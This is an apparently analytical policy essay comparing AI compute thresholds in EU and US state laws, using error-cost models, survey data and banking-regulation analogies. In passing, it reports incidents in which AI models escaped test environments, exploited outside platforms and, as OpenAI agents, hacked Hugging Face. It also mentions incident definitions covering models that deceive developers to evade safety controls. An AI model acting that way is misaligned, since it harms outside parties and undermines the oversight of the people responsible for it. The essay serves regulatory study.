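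Kumar and Manning's forecast implies roughly 84 models in the middle band at the end of 2028. Even if all 84 were in one group and stayed in use, that group would take about 27 years to reach 2,300 model-years, and the other group would need another 84 models. The formula also treats incidents as independent. Models from one company share staff, code and safety methods, so ten of them provide less information than ten models from ten companies.

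Officials would therefore learn very little from a few months without a serious incident. CSIS suggests that regulators might raise their threshold from 10^26 towards 10^27 if models at 10^26 went for months without one. It counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026. If each model had a 2% chance of a serious incident per year, there would be a 97% chance that all three went six months without one, whatever the threshold.

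As the first row of the table shows, regulators would need far fewer model-years if they also counted less serious events, such as a model escaping from a test environment without hurting anyone. But they would then have to show that fewer escapes mean fewer disasters, which is plausible but unproven.

### What a few cases can show

Some questions can be answered with much less data. Suppose that supervising a newly notified model takes the Commission's staff 400 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 200 hours. Records for 16 models would then give the average to within about 100 hours. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, about 15 models a year enter the middle band, so one year of records would almost be enough. At 400 hours each, those 15 models would take 6,000 hours, or a year's work for about four full-time staff. The records would give California a useful estimate of how much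 staff time a lower threshold might require.

Reporting deadlines are also easy to compare. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California normally allows 15. If one breach had to be reported in both places, officials could compare what they knew on day 5 and day 15, and ask whether the earlier report helped anyone limit the damage. Since the company and the breach would be the same, three or four cases might be enough to choose a deadline.

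Even counting the models above each threshold requires better records. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted around 15 models in the middle band in May 2026, while Epoch's own figures from April 2025 included about 28. A model's training compute doesn't shrink, so the two counts must have included different models. The Commission should be able to produce a better count than either, because developers have to notify it when they cross its threshold.

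### California's first year

The fullest assessment of California's SB 53 so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer and a dozen colleagues published in November. They describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims, an approach first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also list which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

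The public can't yet see the main evidence. Developers have had to report critical safety incidents to California since January 2026, but the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing annual summaries only in 2027, and those will be anonymised and aggregated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The state might also receive fewer reports in future, because the California Legislature allowed the office to recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, even if they don't require developers to tell the state.

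The year's events exposed a possible weakness in what developers must report. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), critical incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An AI agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone might not count as any of these, depending on how it did so.

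In response to the Hugging Face hack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither claim, as reported, depends on how much compute OpenAI used. Bonta also alleged that the extent of the violations was unknown because OpenAI had not been transparent. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major AI lab faced the same challenge. A court will have to decide who is right, but the state still claims not to know the extent of the violations almost a year after its transparency law took effect.

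Two days later Newsom released his expert group's recommendations. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident. It also wants independent auditors to test models, possibly with state officials assigning an auditor to each company. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them.

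California's handling of AI audits shows how quickly experience can change a government's mind. In 2025 lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, according to the California State Assembly. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws Newsom signed in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. By November his experts had proposed compulsory testing, after dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

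Illinois could soon provide better evidence about audits. Its law covers the same developers as California's but adds yearly outside audits from 2028. Comparing the two states' incident rates still won't reveal much, because the same companies will operate in both. But officials anywhere could read the published audits and see whether outsiders found problems that the companies had missed. If Congress overrode the state laws before 2028, there would be no audits to learn from. Callander and Harstad's remedy depends on the central government waiting for the results.

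None of the recommendations that CalMatters lists would change the 10^26 threshold, but one could make it less important. The governor's office says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies. If lawmakers took "all" literally, middle-band developers would gain duties in California.

### What the EU has learned so far

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its full powers to enforce them, including fines, only a few months ago, in August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so some older models in the middle band may not meet the rules yet.

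Even with more time, officials would struggle to separate the law's effect from what companies were doing anyway. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found considerable overlap between companies' own published safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice. The code does offer a useful test of whether outside evaluation is practical, because it requires such evaluation unless the model resembles one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find suitable experts. If many developers used the second exception, the Commission would know that Europe needs more evaluators before it extends the duty to more models.

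Release delays are another outcome that a few cases can reveal. In June 2026 John Lidiard and colleagues at GovAI, a research centre, published a study of frontier models that companies had released late, or not at all, in the EU and the UK. The UK has no compute threshold, so at least some of these delays must have causes other than the EU's low threshold.

### Evidence about the number itself

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. This is the most important uncertainty for the state's threshold. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to report incidents if its largest model is in the middle band, so California can't use its own records to find out whether such companies pose that risk.

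The EU can find out whether middle-band models are dangerous before anything goes wrong, because it requires developers to evaluate them. If evaluators tested 50 of these models for a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without help, and found it in none, the true share with that ability could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That result would give some support to a threshold of 10^26, but it wouldn't prove that the band is safe. If they found the ability in even one model, California would know that its threshold can miss a dangerous model. California's Department of Technology could ask the Commission for such results before making its first recommendations on the threshold in 2027.

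## Do different attitudes to risk justify different thresholds?

If the Commission's evaluators found a dangerous ability in one of 50 middle-band models, the EU and California could both accept that result and still disagree about the threshold. A population that dreads missing the one dangerous model, and doesn't much mind examining the other 49, has a reason to prefer a lower threshold. This is a good argument for different thresholds when the harm stays inside the country that chose the threshold. But compute thresholds mostly target harms that cross borders, and there is little evidence that different attitudes to those harms produced the existing gap between the EU's and California's thresholds.

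### Two errors and their costs

A regulator that uses a threshold can mistakenly scrutinize a harmless model, which wastes money and may delay a useful product, or overlook a dangerous one. Lowering the threshold makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely. No threshold eliminates both, because training compute is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

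Extending scrutiny to the middle band is worthwhile for a country if

w × p × H > N × c

where N is the number of models in the band, c is the cost of scrutinizing each one, H is the harm that a dangerous model could cause, and p is the chance that scrutinizing the whole band averts that harm. The weight w is how heavily the population counts a dollar of harm against a dollar spent on prevention.

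Suppose scrutinizing 30 models costs $5 million each, or $150 million in total, and might avert a harm of $10 billion. A country that weighs harm at face value (w = 1) gains if the chance of averting it exceeds 1.5%, which is $150 million divided by $10 billion. A country that gives harm three times the weight (w = 3) gains if the chance exceeds 0.5%.

If the true chance is 1%, scrutiny averts $100 million of harm on average. The first country values that protection at $100 million but would have to pay $150 million for it, so it keeps its threshold at 10^26. The second values the same protection at $300 million, so it chooses 10^25. Neither has made a mistake, since they agree on every fact and differ only in how much they value the protection.

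The choice of weight is a value judgement. Koessler and her co-authors list three such judgements behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of prevention should count, and how to treat uncertainty about both. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these judgements, as regulators in other industries already do. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

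Those figures are limits on risk, whereas a compute threshold is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine. A country with a cautious population can therefore apply most of that caution after the filter. For example, two countries could both examine every model above 10^25 FLOP, and the more cautious one could require stronger safeguards before release.

The argument also requires governments to disagree about values, not only facts. If one government puts the chance of averting the harm at 2% and another at 0.5%, they will choose different thresholds even if they give the harm the same weight, but at least one of them is wrong. They should share evidence, and have no reason to keep their thresholds different. Such factual disagreements could easily be larger than differences in attitude. The face-value country would need a 15% chance if the harm were $1 billion, but only 0.15%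 if it were $100 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closest, and each tenfold increase in the harm cuts the required chance tenfold, while the assumed difference in attitudes changes it only threefold.

### When each country should choose for itself

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard case for local choice in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem concerns public services such as parks, so applying it to compute thresholds is an extension. The theorem applies when a central government couldn't provide the service more cheaply and each district's service doesn't affect other districts. In that case, giving each district the amount that suits its residents produces at least as much total welfare as giving every district the same amount, and more if residents of different districts want different amounts.

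Suppose each of the two countries above faces a separate $10 billion harm and pays $150 million for a 1% chance of averting it. The table shows each country's net gain compared with leaving the middle band alone, calculated using that country's own weight.

| Arrangement | Face-value country | Threefold country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use 10^26 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both use 10^25 | −$50 million | +$150 million | +$100 million |
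| Each chooses for itself | $0 | +$150 million | +$150 million |

Separate choices win by $50 million because the face-value country avoids paying for protection that it doesn't think worth the price.

Trade law offers an example of this freedom. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, members should use international standards as the basis for their rules on food safety and on animal and plant disease. But each member decides what level of protection is appropriate, and may aim for more than those standards provide. According to the agreement, many members call this level the "acceptable level of risk".

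In return, members must base their rules on an assessment of the risks and must not restrict trade more than their chosen level of protection requires. They must also avoid arbitrary differences between the levels they choose in different situations, if those differences amount to discrimination or hidden protectionism. When the evidence is insufficient, a member may adopt a provisional rule, but it must look for better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time. If a rule departs from international standards, another member whose exports suffer can ask for an explanation.

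The SPS Agreement doesn't cover AI models, but its conditions would be a reasonable test for a government that claims its threshold reflects its people's attitude to risk. Neither the EU nor California would pass easily today, because the EU has no review date and California hasn't published a risk assessment that supports 10^26.

The analogy also helps the EU defend a low threshold more than it helps California defend a high one, because the agreement expressly allows members to set stricter rules than an international standard. More importantly, the agreement defines a member's appropriate level of protection as protection of life and health "within its territory". A country that accepts more pesticide on its lettuce mainly endangers people who eat lettuce there, and its neighbours can stop the lettuce at the border. Border checks can't stop a cyberattack that someone carries out over the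 internet using a model in another country.

### When the harm crosses borders

If the $10 billion harm spreads around the world and a country bears only 5% of it, that country's share is $500 million. This is a realistic share for a large economy, as California produces roughly 4% of the world's output. The country still pays the full $150 million if it scrutinizes the band alone, so scrutiny needs a much higher chance of success to be worth the expense.

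| Share of the harm that the country bears | Chance needed at face value | Chance needed at threefold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% |

At a 1% chance, a country that bears 5% of the harm values the scrutiny at $5 million if it weighs harm at face value and at $15 million if it weighs harm threefold. Both figures are far below $150 million, so the country chooses 10^26 either way, and its attitude to risk no longer affects the threshold.

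At a 1% chance, scrutiny averts $100 million of harm at face value, so the world as a whole would gain from the lower line only if people, on average, weigh harm at more than 1.5 times its face value. At a 2% chance, scrutiny averts $200 million of harm, and the world would gain even with harm counted at face value. At any chance between 1.5% and 10%, all countries together would gain from the lower line, but each country acting alone would choose the higher one.

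Whether Oates's no-spillover condition holds depends on the harm. It roughly holds when a chatbot gives its users bad financial advice, because most of the losses fall where the users live. But the EU's systemic-risk duties and the American state laws address large-scale harm. Koessler and colleagues give cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems as the main examples, and none of these would reliably stay in one country. The condition therefore fails for the harms that lawmakers had in mind when they adopted compute thresholds.

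This objection counts against high thresholds more than against different ones. If the EU examines a middle-band model and its developer fixes a flaw in every version, California gains little by examining the model again. California's threshold of 10^26 is then fairly harmless, but only because Europeans bear the burden of caution. EU scrutiny doesn't protect people from models that never reach the EU, and it comes late for models that developers release elsewhere first, as in some of the cases GovAI studied.

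Spillovers do not always favour a single central decision. In *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, Koethenbuerger (2008) showed that greater spillovers can sometimes narrow the welfare gap between central and local choice, in cases where local governments would spend more than a central one. His model is about public spending, but it is a reason not to assume that a shared threshold is better just because harm crosses borders, since governments could agree on a bad number.

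Countries could also agree to share the cost without adopting identical laws. At a 5% chance, a group that together bears 30% of the harm would break even on the $150 million at face value. A member that bears 5% of the harm would need a 30% chance to break even if it acted alone.

### What surveys measure

A government that cites its people's attitudes to risk needs evidence of those attitudes, even for harms confined to its own country. The broadest recent survey is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 of them between January and April 2025 and asked 5,023 Americans the same question about concern in June. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than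 concerned.

About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea. Pew surveyed some countries by telephone and others face-to-face or online, which could distort small differences but probably not one this large.

The thresholds don't follow public concern. If they did, the United States would have one of the lowest in the world and South Korea one of the highest. South Korea and the three American states use the same figure, although Americans are about three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned. Italians and Greeks are about as concerned as Americans, but their threshold is ten times lower.

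However, concern about AI in daily life doesn't show how much catastrophic risk people would accept. Someone may worry about losing a job or talking to a machine on a helpline and give no thought to biological weapons. Pew's questions about trust don't measure this either. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China, but Pew found that people's answers closely followed their general opinion of each power. Within the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

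*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July survey, came somewhat closer by asking about human society instead of daily life. Respondents rated on seven-point scales whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it requires regulation. But a person who chooses "always a risk" may be thinking of a likely small harm or an unlikely huge one, and hasn't said what they would give up to avoid it. The survey also asked whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if it loses some sovereignty. Given the spillovers, that question may be more useful for setting thresholds.

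Some American polls have asked about catastrophe directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Calling something a priority doesn't show how much a person would give up for it. The statement also described a global priority, so agreement with it is little evidence of support for a separate national threshold.

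To measure the weight in the error-cost model, a survey would have to offer respondents a trade. It could ask whether the government should spend $150 million for a 1% chance of averting a $10 billion disaster, then vary the chance until the answer changes. Someone who switches from no to yes at 1.5% counts a dollar of expected harm as one dollar, and someone who switches at 0.5% counts it as three. If researchers asked this in Europe, the United States and South Korea, governments would have a real basis for comparing tolerance of catastrophic risk, which none of the questions above provides.

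Attitudes can also change faster than laws. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share has hardly changed since, and was again 52% when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. A government that matched its threshold to public concern in 2022 would have needed to revise it a year later.

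Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. A national threshold can't suit both groups. The benefit Oates described is largest when people inside each jurisdiction mostly agree with each other and disagree with outsiders, and the surveys show little evidence of that pattern.

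### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

Without direct evidence, people often assume that Europeans are cautious about new technology and Americans are not. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, interpret the AI rules of the EU, the United States and China partly in this way, as different regional judgements about how to balance safety and innovation. If Europe were consistently more cautious, its lower threshold would seem to reflect that caution.

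Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested the general claim in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They suspected that earlier researchers had based their conclusions on famous cases, so they listed 2,878 environmental, health and safety risks from published sources and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the two were equal or impossible to rank. Two researchers scored the risks independently and then resolved their disagreements.

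The average over all 100 risks was very close to zero, and the difference between the two sides was not statistically significant. The individual risks followed several patterns.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
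| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Repeated or complex changes | 12 |

The average shifted slightly towards Europe after about 1990, but by 2004 it was still less than 0.1 in Europe's favour on a scale from −1 to +1.

The method has some bias towards finding no difference. Hammitt and colleagues scored a risk as a tie when they lacked information, as they did for 12 of the 33 risks in the first row. They gave every risk the same importance, so they would have missed a tendency for one side to be stricter about the biggest risks. They also compared laws on paper and didn't examine enforcement. The data end in 2004, long before anyone proposed a compute threshold.

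The political scientist David Vogel concluded instead, in *The politics of precaution* (2012), that American rules were generally stricter from 1960 to 1990 and that European rules then became stricter. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), that only 5% of the risks in the random sample showed the switch Vogel described. Both sides agreed that their findings differed mainly because they had chosen their cases differently.

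Vogel's approach has some merit for AI, because AI is a prominent and politically contested risk, and a random sample includes many obscure risks that may be a poor guide to it. But even among prominent risks, neither Europe nor the United States has been consistently more cautious. In the case studies in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener and Hammitt edited with two others, Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, tobacco smoke and terrorism. Several of these are frightening, low-probability dangers, much like the AI disasters that worry lawmakers, and the United States was stricter about some of them.

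Attitudes to risk are only one possible cause of a stricter rule. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, considered five possible causes: differences in the risks themselves, political systems, perceptions of risk, trade protectionism and legal systems. None fully explained the differences in precaution between the two. A lower European threshold therefore isn't evidence by itself that Europeans fear AI disasters more.

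The way the EU arrived at 10^25 makes that reading even less likely. Chun and colleagues report, citing a podcast, that the figure was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, which the European Parliament and the Commission had demanded. This evidence is second-hand, but if it is right, European institutions that serve the same population disagreed by a factor of 100, while the EU and California differ by a factor of 10. One of those institutions would also have wanted 10^26, the same threshold as in President Biden's order.

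### Regulatory capacity and the location of developers

Governments may have good reasons to set different thresholds even if their people have similar attitudes to risk. Xiaotong Sun, a doctoral researcher, argues in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026) that AI laws diverge because jurisdictions have different values, technology industries and institutions, and that no single model suits them all. She doesn't discuss compute thresholds, but two of her reasons also apply to them. Some regulators can do more than others, and only some jurisdictions are home to the developers.

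A regulator with limited staff might find more of the dangerous models under a higher threshold, because it could examine each model more thoroughly. Suppose it has enough staff to examine ten models a year properly. If a lower threshold gave it 30, each would get a third of the time, and the staff might miss a danger they would have found with a shorter list.

Spillovers weaken this reason but don't remove it. Outsiders still suffer if the regulator misses a dangerous model, but they also benefit from an examination wherever it takes place. It makes sense for the best-equipped regulator to do most of the examining, provided that its law covers the model and it shares what it finds. The SPS Agreement treats limited capacity as something to fix, and developing countries can receive technical help, longer deadlines and temporary exceptions. California could make a similar argument, since Singer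 and colleagues want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models. That would justify a different threshold until the state had hired and trained enough people.

The location of developers is a weaker reason for different thresholds because it changes who pays for scrutiny. Suppose two countries each bear 25% of the harm and weigh it at face value. Developers in the first country would pay 80% of the $150 million cost of scrutiny, and those in the second would pay 5%.

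| | Share of the cost | Share of the harm | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with most of the developers | 80% | 25% | 4.8% |
| Country with few developers | 5% | 25% | 0.3% |
| All countries together | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |

The two countries have the same attitude to risk, but one supports the lower threshold only if the chance is 16 times as high as the other requires. At 3%, the more demanding country would reject scrutiny that benefits the world, while even at 1% the other would demand scrutiny that costs the world more than it saves. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the difference between them, because developers can pass the burden on to foreign customers through higher prices or later releases.

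This explanation fits the gap between the EU and California at least as well as a difference in attitudes does, since most of the largest American developers are based in California. It also fits events inside the EU, where Chun and colleagues describe French President Macron openly lobbying for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, a French company. Sun likewise attributes part of the American conflict between state and federal rules to Silicon Valley's influence.

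A government may legitimately care about local jobs and tax revenue. But a high threshold that protects them also exposes people abroad to risk without benefiting them, a situation Oates's theorem excludes. A government that hosts developers can also more easily inspect their offices and computers, or order them to stop, before a model reaches anyone. Unless it expects developers to leave, those powers are a reason to choose a lower threshold than other countries do.

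## Would one shared threshold make every country miss the same models?

Governments that agree about risk could still have a reason to set different thresholds, because a shared threshold might be wrong and would then leave the same dangerous models unexamined in every country (a common-mode failure). Legal scholars have developed this argument furthest for banks. It works badly for compute thresholds, because a model too small for the lowest threshold is also too small for every higher one. A low threshold somewhere provides the protection, whether or not other countries match it. Governments would gain more from using different kinds of test than from setting different compute thresholds.

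### How bank rules failed everywhere at once

Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, partly blames the 2008 financial crisis on the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital. Capital is the owners' share of a bank's funding, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. The first accord, issued in July 1988, aimed to make national capital rules converge, as Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015) explains in its report on a lecture by Romano, a Yale law professor.

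The Basel accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset first multiplied by a risk weight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American rules gave most home loans a weight of 50% and top-rated securities backed by home loans a weight of 20%. A bank with $100 million of home loans therefore needed $4 million of capital (8% of $50 million). If it sold the loans and bought top-rated securities backed by similar loans, it needed only $1.6 million, even though repayment still depended on much the same homeowners.

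Because so many countries followed Basel, banks around the world had the same reason to buy these securities. Many paid for them with short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. According to figures Romano cites, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of this debt funded in dollars in January 2007. Banks from outside the United States accounted for $412 billion of it, or 58%.

When American house prices fell, investors couldn't tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing short-term loans to all of them. Banks then had to sell assets at very low prices, which reduced the value of similar assets at other banks. In Romano's account, the shared rule spread an American housing problem to banks in other countries by encouraging them to hold the same assets.

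Romano accepts that varied rules have drawbacks and doesn't claim they would prevent every crisis. In an earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, she proposed keeping the Basel system but letting a country depart from it once other regulators had reviewed its plan. Those regulators would monitor the results and withdraw permission if the departure increased systemic risk, the risk that trouble in the financial system damages the wider economy.

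The usual argument for common rules is that bank failures cross borders. A country that lets its banks hold too little capital endangers its neighbours, and its banks can undercut more careful competitors. Romano accepts part of this argument, since Romano's review process would stop a country from choosing a rule that made everyone less safe.

Banks can also be alike even when countries regulate them differently. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) share Romano's worry about sameness but focus on the banks themselves. They write that the largest banks operate in the same global markets and have become very similar. A single international rule could address that similarity directly, for example by requiring more capital from banks whose holdings resemble those of other banks.

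### Why compute thresholds share a blind spot

Romano doesn't discuss AI, and compute thresholds differ from risk weights in an important way. Two countries' risk weights can be wrong about different assets. One country might underestimate the danger of mortgages and the other the danger of government bonds, so a bank that looked safe under one set of rules might look risky under the other. Compute thresholds, however, all rank models in the same order, by training compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU's threshold, so it must also be below California's, which is higher.

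If C is the training compute of a dangerous model, then

chance that every regulator misses it = chance that C is below the lowest threshold

The higher thresholds don't appear in the equation. Suppose there are 20 dangerous models, of which 6 were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, 9 with between 10^25 and 10^26, and 5 with more than 10^26.

| Arrangement | Missed by the EU | Missed by California | Missed by both |
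|---|---|---|---|
| EU at 10^25, California at 10^26 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Both at 10^25 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both at 10^26 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A shared threshold of 10^25 misses the same number of models as the existing mix of national thresholds. A shared threshold of 10^26 misses many more, but only because it is higher.

The shared lower threshold might even do better than the mixture once examiners get to work. Suppose both governments examined every model they covered, and each overlooked the danger in 30% of dangerous models, independently of the other. Under the existing thresholds only the EU would examine the 9 dangerous models in the middle band, and it would overlook about 3 of them. If California examined them too, both would overlook only 9%, or about 1. (California would need stronger duties to get this benefit.)

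The equation assumes that both laws count compute in the same way and could apply to the same models. The first assumption matters little. The EU and California count somewhat differently, but their totals for a model would have to differ more than tenfold before California covered a model that the EU missed. The second assumption matters more, because a developer might sell a model in California but not in Europe. If its compute fell between the two existing thresholds, neither government would examine it, whereas California would if it also used 10^25.

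### Independent safeguards and common flaws

Diversity helps most when safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. If three inspectors each miss 30% of dangerous models independently, the share that all three miss is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a flaw the inspectors share, such as a test that can't detect one kind of danger. All three miss that 20% together. Among the remaining 80%, each inspector misses 10 points' worth, or one model in eight, and all three miss the same model only once in 512. The total is

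0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)³ ≈ 0.202, or about 20%

Each inspector is as good as before, but the group now misses seven times as many models. The next table shows what happens as governments add more safeguards. It also compares both cases with a set of compute thresholds, the lowest of which misses 30%.

| Number of safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the common flaw | All miss, if they are compute thresholds |
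|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% | 30% |

Compute thresholds are therefore an extreme case of a common flaw, and they go out of date for the same reason. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, it improves tenfold in about 53 months, so an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take only 10^25 by about March 2028. The EU's lower threshold delays the same failure by roughly four and a half years.

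Romano's argument about incentives applies better to compute thresholds. The Basel weights did damage by changing what banks bought, and a compute threshold could similarly change how developers build models. A developer near the threshold might rely more on computation that the law doesn't count, such as the work a model does when it answers a question. If every government counted compute the same way, every developer would have a reason to exploit the same gap. The EU's rule on synthetic data already closes one gap that California leaves open. Counting different kinds of compute can therefore protect people in a way that setting different numerical thresholds can't.

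### Claude models and the 10^26 threshold

A shared threshold of 10^26 FLOP might already be missing some of the most capable models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and he gave no totals for individual models. He also had a reason to say so, since Anthropic wants Congress to adopt a threshold of 10^25. Still, he is in a position to know, and the claim fits what the company has said before. In 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model. The programmer Simon Willison quoted that statement on his blog.

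If McCandlish is right, most of Anthropic's new models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded the threshold. But SB 53 requires developers to report only critical incidents that involve a frontier model, so a serious incident with a Claude model below the threshold could go unreported.

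McCandlish also says that a California review found that relying on this threshold left incidents such as the Hugging Face hack outside the law's scope. The state's Government Operations Agency published the review, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Neither the Governor of California's announcement of the review nor CalMatters' account of its recommendations mentions the compute threshold, so neither confirms McCandlish's claim. It would still be natural for the review to discuss the hack, since Governor Newsom's order on AI oversight responded to incidents of that kind, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026).

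Even if he describes the finding correctly, the threshold is only part of the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so figures for Claude don't show whether the models responsible were above or below 10^26 FLOP. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident might also exclude a hack that hurt nobody, even if the model took 10^27 FLOP to train. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 without changing that definition could leave the next such hack unreported.

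The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may have covered the Claude models that California's missed, but McCandlish didn't say whether they took that much compute. The best clue is the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic put at "a few tens of millions of dollars". At an assumed $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's larger models from 2026 probably took at least as much compute, so the EU's threshold probably covered them too, but the smallest new models may have been below both thresholds. The Commission should know from developers' notifications which models exceeded its threshold.

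If this estimate is right, the EU's threshold covered models that a higher one would have missed, as a low threshold should, and it would have covered them just as well if California had used the same number. But if the EU had copied Biden's figure in 2023, no compute threshold now in force would cover most of these models.

### When a shared number would be a bad bargain

That last possibility is the best reason to be wary of a shared threshold. Nobody knows the right number in advance, and governments that negotiate a common one might settle on 10^26. In the earlier example with 20 dangerous models, let q be the chance that they choose the higher threshold. The expected number of models that everyone misses is then

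6 × (1 − q) + 15 × q = 6 + 9q

The existing mixture of thresholds misses 6 models. If negotiators are equally likely to choose either number, the shared threshold misses 10.5 on average. Any chance that they settle on 10^26 makes negotiating worse than keeping the mixture on this measure, unless the talks bring some other benefit.

There could be a substantial chance that countries would settle on 10^26. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use that threshold, and so do the main bills in Congress. Kumar and Manning note that the American government also used it in the AI Diffusion Framework, a 2025 export rule, to identify the "controlled models" that faced extra requirements. Negotiators might instead compromise at about 3 × 10^25, and models in the lower half of the band would then fall below the threshold in every country.

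The EU therefore has a good reason to keep its threshold at 10^25 while other governments insist on 10^26. But this is an argument for a low threshold, so it would no longer justify a difference if the other governments offered to adopt 10^25.

A shared threshold can also be too strict. If models in the middle band turned out to be harmless, a worldwide threshold of 10^25 would impose pointless work in every country, and there would be no major market left in which to observe how such models fare without it. This is the error that Howell fears most from global rules. But keeping California's threshold at 10^26 spares developers less work than it seems to, because those who sell in Europe have to evaluate their models anyway. If 27 of 30 harmless middle-band models are on sale there, only the other 3 escape evaluation.

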